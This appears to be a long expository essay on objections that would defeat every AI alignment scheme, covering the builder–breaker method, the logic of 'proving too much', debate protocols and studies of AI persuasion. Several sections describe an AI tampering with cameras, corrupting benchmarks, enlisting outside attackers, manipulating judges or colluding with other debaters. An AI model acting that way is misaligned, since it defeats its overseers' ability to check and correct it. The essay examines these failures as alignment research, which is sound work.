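# When an objection would defeat every AI alignment scheme: what it proves and what it does not

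## Objections that apply to every alignment scheme

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what their developers intend, but researchers use the word "alignment" in several ways. In the plainest usage that *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes, an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning a system means making it better at its job. Others use the word only for what a system is trying to do. They would call an assistant misaligned if it understood an instruction and worked against it, but not if it misread the instruction while trying to follow it. The second usage matters more here because most people in the field fear a very capable system that works against its developers.

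An alignment scheme is a specified way of building or training an AI so that it does what its developers intend. The best-known scheme is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Such a scheme needs an overseer, the person or group whose judgements are used to train, check or correct the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a safety layer that should make harms rarer and less severe but cannot deal with every risk.

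The overseer's job gets harder as the AI gets better at the work. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Protocols for this exist and have shown progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), companies increasingly have AI systems oversee other AI systems, even in safety evaluations, which leaves human operators struggling to verify the oversight. Developers also can't assume that a high rating means good supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if raters' judgement has weakened, training on their approval would favour systems that weaken it further.

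Most objections to an alignment scheme concern something particular to it, such as too few raters or a badly chosen reward. A universal objection is one that, if it defeats one alignment scheme, defeats every conceivable one. One candidate is the objection that a capable enough AI could talk its overseers into anything. This seems to defeat any scheme that relies on human judgement at some point, and it is hard to think of a scheme that doesn't. It is unclear how anyone should respond to a universal objection, and the problem is easiest to see in a research method that depends on objections.

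### Builders and breakers

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He is looking for schemes that never produce what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the two roles builder and breaker. The builder proposes a way of training an AI, and the breaker answers with a test case in which the training might go wrong. The builder says what behaviour the training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad behaviour that it could produce instead. The builder may then dispute the scenario by asking for more and more detail to expose an inconsistency. If one turns up,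 the breaker has to find a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder has to propose a new algorithm. One researcher can play both roles.

The breaker challenges a scheme with a failure story, a concrete and plausible account of how the scheme ends in serious misalignment. A story counts as plausible if it doesn't contradict anything known about the world, even if it is unlikely. A scheme also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning so much more expensive or less capable than an unaligned system that developers would have strong reasons to abandon it.

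Most techniques for avoiding misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise, and nobody knows those facts for systems that do not yet exist. A scheme with no plausible failure story would work however the facts turned out, which is one reason to set such a high standard. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a scheme that works on AI of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, with no time left to develop another. The standard is also practical, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is much quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a scheme that meets this standard at 25 to 50 per cent.

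### An AI that makes the video look good

Christiano's first example is a scheme based on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and acts through motor commands. Its developers train a generative model to predict what the cameras will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and score the futures in them, and the developers train another model to predict those scores. Once in use, the AI searches for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

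In the failure story, the generative model comes to predict the world better than the people doing the scoring. Some plans gain the AI influence in ways that the model predicts but no human viewer can see. The AI can use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a fiction. It is generally easier to make a camera show a wonderful scene than to make the world wonderful, so the fiction can outscore every real future. A search for high scores therefore selects a plan that includes tampering. A strong search and video that can differ from reality are enough to cause this, even if nobody gave the AI a preference for deception.

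Christiano checks that a story like this is coherent by adding details. The AI's task might be to design a computing cluster. It could edit some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no human understands, send an innocuous-looking email that actually enlists an outside attacker, and eventually corrupt the benchmarks its developers use to judge the cluster. Christiano thought this kind of cheating was "pretty likely eventually" but far from certain. He rejects the scheme whatever the exact odds, because the story is consistent with everything he knows.

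The flaw to fix is also clear. The people scoring the videos could not tell what was happening, so the builder gives them help. In iterated amplification, AI assistants answer pieces of a question that is too hard for a person to judge whole. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The breaker replies that the generative model may have inferred things these helpers cannot discover, such as what code is running on a computer that no camera shows. Gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network's parameters, produced the model by searching an enormous range of candidate models of the world, and no assistant could redo that search in small pieces. Developers who decline to use such a model fall behind competitors, but trusting it brings back the problem of tampered cameras.

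The builder next tries searching only among models of the world that a person could understand with assistance. Christiano calls this family of schemes imitative generalisation. In his story of how the simplest version fails, the search finds a model written entirely in terms of things like atoms. Facts about how atoms add up to people and objects would make that model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. A person using the model could then predict every pixel without learning whether anyone had touched the camera. This story turned out to be inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains the computer. But he could find no such flaw in a milder version, in which the model is merely lower-level or more alien than human concepts, so he went back to revising the scheme.

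### When a story leaves nothing to change

Each of those failure stories ruled out a design and showed the builder which part to change. It could show this only because some other design seemed able to avoid the failure. Much everyday alignment work follows the same pattern. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026) describes automated researchers, built on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8, that mitigate one alignment failure at a time, with an objective benchmark to test whether each fix works. Such a benchmark is useful because only some fixes pass it.

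Still, *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a post that treats the game as cooperative, recommends counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. In one of its examples, whatever behaviour developers try to teach through feedback, their feedback will also fit an AI that has learned to model the feedback process in detail and do whatever earns good marks. This objection applies to every scheme that relies on feedback alone. The builder can respond with a proposal by Everitt and colleagues, cited in the post, under which people rate hypothetical situations as well as the AI's present one, so that they can give low marks to a hypothetical case in which the AI has corrupted its own reward. The repair is incomplete, since an AI might try to manipulate judges who are outside the situation they are rating, but the builder and breaker can continue the game by arguing about it.

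A breaker can widen the objection further, from "the people scoring the video cannot see the tampering" to the claim that a capable enough AI could make any overseer believe anything. This claim applies whether AI assistants report to an overseer, an overseer judges a debate, or someone has to confirm that a supposedly understandable model of the world has been understood. The builder can change any or all of these parts, and the same objection still applies. It doesn't help the builder decide what to build next, even though it looks like the most damaging objection a breaker could make.

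A universal objection claims more than a long run of failures does. If they cannot solve their problem, Christiano and colleagues hope at least for a test case that defeats all the algorithms they can think of. Such a case would leave open the algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. A universal objection covers those too, and so it needs some reason that holds for all of them in advance. Four objections offer such a reason:

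- A sufficiently capable AI could persuade its overseers of anything, so their approval is worthless as a check at whatever stage a scheme calls for it.
- No finite amount of data determines what people value, because many different accounts of their values fit the same choices, ratings and statements equally well.
- Every scheme optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want, and under strong enough optimisation the proxy and the real aim come apart.
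- Nobody can foresee the particular actions of an agent more capable than themselves, so nobody can guarantee beforehand that those actions will be safe.

### Three conclusions from the same objection

If one of these objections looks sound, a person who accepts it could conclude that alignment is impossible and that designing further schemes is a waste of effort, since no conceivable scheme escapes the objection. This would not make the builder–breaker method a failure. Christiano counts a general account of why alignment could be impossible as a second way for his research to succeed, since it might show which extra assumptions about the world any working scheme would need.

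A different conclusion is that effort should go into non-alignment approaches, such as a pause in development or an outright ban, which reduce risk without aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Even someone who thinks alignment is possible may favour these approaches if they think nobody will find a working scheme in time. But these approaches have difficulties too. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that developers could avoid the tampered cameras by not building systems that choose plans no human can follow. They fear, however, that such systems will turn out to be very effective and that someone will deploy one despite everybody's best efforts.

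If no scheme could ever pass the test, the breaker may also be asking for something that people do without everywhere else. In the discussion under his post, Christiano considers whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case. His gut response is to wonder why that would be possible, yet people build bridges anyway. He is more hopeful about alignment because misalignment seems to him closer to a malicious file that starts logging a user's keystrokes when the user unzips it. He thinks competent programming should be able to rule that out, whatever turns out to be true about compression.

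A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* objects that the game leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are considering only a tiny, contorted set of solutions. In the commenter's view, they dismiss basic reinforcement learning when they could have asked under what conditions an AI would learn to model its own feedback, a question that experiments might partly settle. The post's author replies that the builder can make exactly that argument. He suspects that if researchers treat a counterexample as decisive and never return to the schemes it seemed to eliminate, the mistake may lie in how they play the game rather than in its rules.

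## How the charge of proving too much works

A common reply to an objection that would defeat every alignment scheme is that it proves too much. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, uses the phrase for an argument that supports false conclusions as easily as true ones. Its example is the argument that nobody should engage in genetic engineering because of the Nazis. The same reasoning would imply that nobody should eat vegetables, because Hitler ate them.

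A critic can charge an argument with proving too much without finding the mistake in it. The critic builds a parallel argument with the same form, about a case where people already know the answer, and points out that it gives the wrong answer there. Whether the charge succeeds against a universal objection depends on exactly what the objection rules out, even though ruling out so much makes it look like an easy target.

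### The lost island

The classic case is from the eleventh century. Anselm of Canterbury defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that even someone who denies that God exists understands those words, so the being exists at least in that person's understanding. He also held that existing in reality as well is greater than existing only in the understanding. So if the being existed only there, people could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

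Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered in *In Behalf of the Fool* with the story of a lost island, richer and more excellent than any other land. Anyone can understand the description, so the island exists in the understanding. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, and if the island did not, any real country would surpass it, so the island must exist. Gaunilo wrote that if someone seriously offered him this proof, he would not know which of them was the greater fool. He suggested that the fault lay in reasoning from the island's excellence before showing that the island was real.

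Anselm denied that Gaunilo's island argument was parallel to his own. He promised to find the lost island and give it to anyone who could show that his reasoning fitted something else. The encyclopedia entry *Gaunilo (fl. 11th century)* says that Anselm never explains why the island example fails, but the first chapter of his reply suggests an explanation. He argues there that people can conceive of the non-existence of anything made of parts, but not of the greatest conceivable being. An island has parts. This may not save his proof, but it is the right kind of defence, because it identifies a difference between the cases that the argument might depend on.

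Philosophers still use Gaunilo's method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* describes a proof of God's existence by the logician Kurt Gödel, which starts from a set of "positive" properties. If that set is built from as few as seven independent properties, parallel proofs establish the existence of 720 distinct God-like creatures. These parallel proofs cast doubt on Gödel's, but they don't show which of his axioms is wrong, so the mistake is still hard to find.

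### A quick way to refute an argument

The charge of proving too much had a name by the nineteenth century. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836), Richard Whately treated it as an indirect way to refute a premise by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. The argument then proves, besides its intended conclusion, another that is "manifestly inadmissible" (quoted in Moti Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much*). Gilbart added in 1857 that the extra conclusion must be one that neither side in the dispute accepts.

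The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Proving Too Much* (2013), recommends the charge mainly because it is quick to make. If someone says that nobody can be an atheist because God's existence can't be disproved, he replies that nobody could then disbelieve in Bigfoot either. He also uses it against the argument that abortion is wrong because people cannot will that their own mothers had aborted them. He replies that someone conceived through rape cannot will that a policeman had prevented it, yet this is no reason to stop the police from preventing rape. He says this reply took him five seconds, whereas a full answer would have required a theory of what it means to will something and of what people owe to those who don't yet exist.

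Several readers had reservations about the charge. One commented that it shows an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is. Another objected that it always relies on an analogy, and that the analogy is usually what is in dispute. A bad analogy takes five seconds to state, but explaining why it is bad may take much longer.

### Three readings of the charge

Mizrahi thinks the older accounts are incomplete. A critic who says that an argument proves too much might mean that one of its premises is false, that its premises give inconclusive support, or that its form is invalid. The objection that no finite data determines what people value can show the difference. Written out in full, it might run:

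1. Any finite set of choices, ratings and statements fits many different accounts of what people value.
2. When the data fit many different accounts of something, no AI can learn the right account from them.
3. So no AI can learn from finite data what people value.

A parallel argument can be made about handwritten digits instead of values. Many rules for telling a 1 from a 7 fit any finite set of labelled images, including rules that agree with every label in the set and reverse the answer everywhere else. By premise 2, no AI could learn to read digits from examples, but programs trained this way read them very well.

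**A false premise.** Here the critic accepts that the conclusion would follow if both premises were true. Since the conclusion about digits is false, at least one premise of the digit argument must be too. Premise 2 must be the false one, because the data do fit many rules. The objection about values depends on the same general premise, so it fails too.

Mizrahi's general scheme infers that the original argument has a false premise because a parallel argument of the same form has one. This does not always follow. "All metals conduct electricity, copper is a metal, so copper conducts electricity" has the same form as "all woods conduct electricity, oak is a wood, so oak conducts electricity", but only the argument about oak has a false premise. The inference is safe when both arguments rely on the same false premise, as in the digit case, or when whatever makes a premise false in one argument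 also makes its counterpart false in the other. Anselm's defence relies on the fact that these conditions can fail, since a claim can be true of the greatest conceivable being and false of an island.

People often leave out premise 2 and argue that because the data fit many accounts, no AI can learn the right one. The critic accepts that the data are ambiguous for both values and digits. The digit argument then goes from a true premise to a false conclusion, so its form is invalid, and the argument about values has the same form. This is the same gap as before, but it appears as a bad inference rather than a false premise because the objector left premise 2 out.

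**Inconclusive support.** A more cautious objector might claim only that ambiguous data are a reason to doubt that an AI will learn people's values. The digit case shows that learning can succeed despite ambiguity, so ambiguity alone doesn't settle the question, though it may still give some reason for doubt. Against this reading, a critic only needs a parallel argument whose conclusion is implausible, rather than obviously false as the other readings require. Such a parallel weakens the objection without refuting it.

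The objector can answer this charge with a better objection, one that explains how learning human values differs from learning to read digits. A program that reads digits needs only a rule that works on images like those in its training data, not the one true rule, and its developers can check it on fresh images. A superintelligence might face situations unlike anything in its training data, where rival accounts of human values disagree and nobody can tell which answer is right.

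Alexander's readers discuss an example that works the same way. One person argues that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and another replies that marriage would then be wrong because some spouses are violent. A commenter accepts the reply and argues instead that slavery is wrong because slaves cannot leave a place where someone might beat them. The reply defeats the original argument but not the revised one, which doesn't apply to marriage.

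### Every scheme, or every subject

An objection doesn't prove too much just because it would rule out every alignment scheme. Nobody knows that some scheme works, so the conclusion that none does might be true. That conclusion also fails Gilbart's condition, because the objector accepts it.

Conservation of energy rules out every machine that does work forever without fuel. An inventor can't defend a new perpetual motion machine by pointing out that the law rules out all the others too, because the law is right about all of them. But suppose someone argued that no machine can do useful work because every machine loses energy to friction. That argument would also rule out the inventor's design, but it proves too much, because it would rule out windmills and steam engines, which do useful work.

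An objection can defeat every way of aligning an AI without being a faulty argument. The charge of proving too much succeeds only if the same reasoning applies just as well to something outside AI alignment that people know works.

A critic can test an objection by removing its references to AI and checking what else the reasoning applies to. If the reasoning never uses the fact that the AI is more capable than its overseers, it probably also applies to employees, students and companies, and people manage to work with all of these. If the reasoning depends on a large gap in ability, a fair comparison must involve a large gap too. Such cases are harder to find, so the objection is harder to test, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

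Present-day AI can provide counterexamples to careless versions of an objection. If an argument implied that no model trained on human ratings could ever do what its users ask, ordinary chatbots would be counterexamples, since they often do. An objection limited to superintelligence can't be refuted this way, because no superintelligence exists yet.

Wider objections also need stronger assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most attempts to refute all arguments like Anselm's at once rely on claims far more controversial than those needed to reject the arguments. The breaker who rejected Christiano's video-scoring scheme had to assume only that viewers could miss some tampering. To reject every scheme on similar grounds, a breaker has to assume that no overseer could catch such tampering, whatever help they had.

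### Deciding that a conclusion is absurd

The charge also requires both sides to agree that the parallel conclusion is false. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on this kind of dispute, explains that the same conditional supports two opposite arguments. Given "if A, then B", a person who accepts A can infer B, and a person who rejects B can infer that A is false. Both inferences are valid, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to make.

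The essay borrows two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Suppose every polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a rational solution. Then *x*² = 2 has a solution *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* are whole numbers, so *p*² = 2*q*². The highest power of 2 that divides *p*² has an even exponent, and the highest power that divides 2*q*² has an odd one. Since *p*² and 2*q*² are equal, the same exponent must be both even and odd. Mathematicians take this as proof that the supposition was false. Now suppose every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind. Then *x*² = −1 has one, and it can't be positive, negative or zero. Mathematicians could have called this absurd too, but they accepted the new number, called it *i*, and found it very useful.

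A builder may find "alignment is impossible" as absurd as a number that is both even and odd, while an objector sees only an unwelcome discovery. To settle whether the objection proves too much, they need a parallel conclusion that both of them reject, such as "no program can read handwriting". The essay warns that people who reject any argument with an unacceptable conclusion can protect almost any belief.

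A successful charge also doesn't show that alignment is possible. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes the philosopher Gary Drescher on the difference between invalidating an argument, by finding a false premise or a step that doesn't follow, and countering it with an argument for the opposite conclusion. If a universal objection fails, there is one less reason to expect every scheme to fail, but each scheme still has to be judged on its own merits.

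### Which schemes fail in which worlds

"Every scheme fails" is also ambiguous about whether the schemes all fail in the same circumstances. Unknown facts about AI, such as what very capable neural networks learn from their training, could turn out in different ways, and we can call each possibility a world. A breaker with a failure story for every scheme has shown that each scheme fails in some world, but different schemes may fail in different worlds. It doesn't follow that they all fail in any single world.

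Two schemes and two worlds are enough to show the difference:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | works | fails |
| Scheme B | fails | works |

Suppose there are two schemes, A and B, and two possible worlds. A works only in world 1, and B works only in world 2. Every scheme then fails in some world, but there is no world in which every scheme fails.

Both A and B would fail a worst-case standard, which requires a scheme to survive every plausible failure story. But one of them works whichever world is real, so their failure doesn't show that alignment is impossible. The developers don't know which one to use, and if the worlds are equally likely, either choice has a 50% chance of working.

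If developers could learn from an experiment, in time, whether they are in the world where A works or the one where B works, they could run it and then use the right scheme. That plan is itself a scheme that works in both worlds, so a universal objection has to defeat it too. If every conceivable scheme fails in some world, even though no single world defeats them all, developers must be unable to find out which world they are in before they have to commit to a scheme. An objector who relies on this should explain why the evidence would come too late.

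Suppose there is also a world 3, in which no scheme works. Then "in some world every scheme fails" is true, but alignment is impossible only if world 3 is the real one. The combined scheme would fail a worst-case standard because it fails in world 3, even though no other scheme could do better there. It would still pass a relative success standard, which requires a scheme to work only in worlds where some scheme could.

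### Dismissing arguments without answering them

The charge of proving too much can itself become a way to avoid thinking. LessWrong's *Fully general counterargument* defines the term as an argument that someone can use to discount any conclusion they dislike. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls explaining to a man that clever people are good at defending their own mistakes. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a "sophisticated arguer" without pointing to any particular flaw. The accusation would have worked equally well against anything Yudkowsky said.

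A builder can answer any universal objection with "That would defeat every scheme, so it proves too much" without examining its premises. A breaker can misuse a universal objection just as easily by rejecting each new proposal unread. The objection's generality alone doesn't make rejecting proposals unread unreasonable, since a patent examiner who does this with perpetual motion machines is usually right. But the examiner relies on a well-tested law that doesn't rule out working engines, and a breaker needs some comparable reason to trust the objection.

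Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) describes a related abuse, applying a strict standard only where it suits you. He imagines the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief who tells ranchers that nothing stays the same over time, so the cows are no longer theirs, but who expects his banker to recognise him as the same person who deposited his money. In another example, a "Science Czar" rejects a study that favours the minimum wage because its statistical threshold is too lax. He rejects a stricter study because it only shows a correlation, and worries that a randomised trial across whole countries might reflect publication bias. But he accepts a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof that the minimum wage is harmful.

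Alexander admits that each of the Czar's criticisms makes sense on its own, but the Czar's treatment of the restaurants shows that he applies them selectively. Alexander's test is whether a person would apply the same argument to everything else, so he doesn't object to a statistician who finds nearly everything insufficiently rigorous. In a debate about alignment, someone who rejects every scheme because they can imagine it failing, but supports a pause without asking how a pause might fail, would fail this test. So would a builder who demands proof that a universal objection is sound but trusts a favourite scheme after a few encouraging experiments.

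Finding such a double standard discredits the person's use of the objection but does not refute the objection itself. Heraclitus could be a thief and still be right about identity. Someone who holds alignment to a stricter standard than a pause can become consistent either by relaxing the standard for alignment or by applying the stricter standard to both and rejecting both.

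## The objection that a capable AI could persuade its overseers of anything

Researchers can partly test the first of the four universal objections, because they can measure how well AI systems persuade people and how well people judge arguments between AI systems. Written out in full, the objection runs:

1. An overseer's verdict depends on what the overseer sees, and only indirectly on what is true.
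2. If an AI is capable enough, some output available to it would win the overseer's approval whatever the truth.
3. Training or search that aims at approval will find that output.
4. So every scheme that relies on a human judge fails.

Much of this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, which is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In item 18, Yudkowsky points out that an AI can earn a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it, so a high reward is not reliable evidence that the AI did what they wanted. In item 20, he adds that human raters make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns which bad outputs they would overrate.

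Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the complete design of an air conditioner still wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because the design relies on physics they had never heard of. In item 36, Yudkowsky argues that human minds are just as poorly understood today, so he expects a superintelligence to defeat people in ways they couldn't follow even if they saw its strategy.

He doesn't go as far as step 4, though. He writes that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, but that developers are not on course to solve these problems in time and on the first attempt that matters.

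### Three claims in one

Premises 2 and 3 conflate three claims: that a persuasive output exists, that the AI can find it and get it to the overseer, and that training favours producing it.

People sometimes approve bad work, so there is almost certainly some output that would win approval it doesn't deserve. But an overseer might approve a program with a subtle security hole and still refuse to hand over control of the company's servers, whatever the AI wrote. The objection succeeds only if at least one disastrous plan could win approval.

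The AI also has to find the output that would persuade its overseers. Every safe has a combination that opens it, but a burglar with three guesses will probably fail. A superintelligence would guess far better than a burglar because it could reason about the overseer, but how much better depends on how much it can send, how often, and whether it sees the response. Yudkowsky himself allows that a superintelligence might not beat a person at tic-tac-toe, which is simple enough for people to play perfectly. Elsewhere in the list he says that producing outputs that people look at is probably enough for a much smarter AI to escape their control. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) accepts that a strong misaligned AI might talk someone into something dangerous, but considers a single short sentence unlikely to be enough. Both claims are guesses, because nobody can test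 them on a superintelligence.

Finally, training on approval favours a misleading output only if it wins more approval than the alternatives the AI tries. In the video-scoring story from *My research methodology*, the search picks the fake footage because it scores higher than footage of any real future. If honest work scored just as well, or if someone gained by exposing the fake, the search might not pick it. The objector needs this third claim to explain how an AI could come to manipulate people when nobody wanted it to. If the AI already had reasons to deceive people, it could look for a persuasive output itself, and the objector would need only the first two claims.

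### What else the argument would rule out

Jurors judge from what lawyers show them, and peer reviewers from what authors submit. Courts and scientific journals make mistakes, but people still have good reason to trust them to some extent, so the mere possibility of a misleading presentation doesn't make a verdict worthless. The objector therefore has to rely on the persuader being far more capable than the judge, and courts and journals are weak evidence about that case.

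Parents and small children are a better comparison. Many parents can convince a four-year-old that Father Christmas exists but can't persuade the same child to go to bed. Even a large gap in ability seems to give more power over some beliefs and decisions than others, although the gap between people and a superintelligence might be much larger.

The same reasoning applies to the officials who would enforce a pause in AI development. They too decide based on what they see, and a developer who wanted an exemption could have an AI argue for it. If the pause came early enough, they would at least not face the most persuasive AIs.

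However, the objection applies only to schemes that rely on a person whose verdict comes after the AI has had a chance to influence it. An AI can't persuade a program that checks mathematical proofs, or change ratings that people finished before it existed. Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, also learned under a judge it couldn't persuade, because the rules of the game decide who has won.

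An objector could reply that somebody still has to choose what the program checks and decide whether to trust the result. That person could make both decisions before the AI runs, but couldn't then correct a mistake that only showed up later. Schemes without a live judge may still fail, but not because the AI persuaded someone, so the persuasion objection doesn't defeat every scheme.

### Setting two AIs against each other

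Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The debates are for training, and once the system is in use it can answer questions without a debate.

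Suppose the debate is about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to hear only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, not everything about both places.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much this could achieve in principle. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. *H* alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI can offer evidence *x* for *H* to check, the pair can answer the questions in the class NP, which have the form "is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true?" If a second AI can respond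 with *y*, the first wins only if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y*. With a polynomial number of turns, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, so Bob picks that half and they repeat the process inside it. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

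This works because the debaters play perfectly and the judge gets the last step right. With real people and real AI systems, debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, could see only a few pixels of each image. Shown six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. Then two players who could see the whole image took turns choosing which six pixels to reveal. One argued for the correct digit, and the other for a wrong digit chosen in advance. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. But when the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess,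 the judge was right on only 74.4% of images with six pixels.

Both players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the liar could try thousands of continuations before each move. It still failed on most images, which suggests that a winning lie doesn't always exist when an equally strong opponent can answer it. However, the liar could only reveal true pixels, whereas a debater using language can make things up.

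Debate gives the persuader an equally capable opponent, who can win by exposing attempts at manipulation to the judge. Keeping statements short also limits what either debater can do before the other replies. Irving and colleagues are uneasy about relying on these safeguards. They hope that training will keep both debaters honest, but a sudden large lapse might go uncorrected if nothing else keeps the system safe. They also worry that if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, nothing the other says will change the judge's mind. Yudkowsky worries that AIs able to reason about each other's code could agree to cooperate instead of exposing each other.

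### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose even when the judge has no biases to exploit. In the prime-counting example, Bob can work out which half of the range Alice has miscounted. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that a dishonest Alice can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that Bob has no feasible way to find the false one, even if both know a flaw exists somewhere. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which had already arisen in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

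Prover–estimator debate is a reply to this problem. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and he wins because she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

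Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change its conclusion much. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and needs all of them to be true. Lowering the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from about 90% to about 37%. An argument like this can be correct and still lose, because the protocol rejects true arguments that it can't distinguish from false ones.

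The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the error, and the corrected version uses a different definition. The theorem assumes that the human judge correctly answers the small questions at the end of a debate. It shows how to stop a debater from winning by hiding a flaw, but not how to stop one from manipulating the judge.

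### How far AI moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online. Others were the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, or professional fundraisers.

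| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6%.

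The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could deliver. This matters for whether an AI can get a persuasive output to its overseer, because developers can control how much it sends.

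The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. But participants heard only one side, much like an overseer who gets advice from a single AI. In a debate, the judge also hears from an opponent.

### How well people judge AI debates

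Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared these two arrangements in experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and about half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. People who questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

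Some of the gain from debate may not be due to the arguments. Guessing would give 50%, so a group that starts at 41.3% would probably improve even if its members answered at random the second time. After the debate, the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but this result came from reanalysing the same data, not from a separate experiment.

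*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it didn't consistently make judges more accurate than they were on their own.

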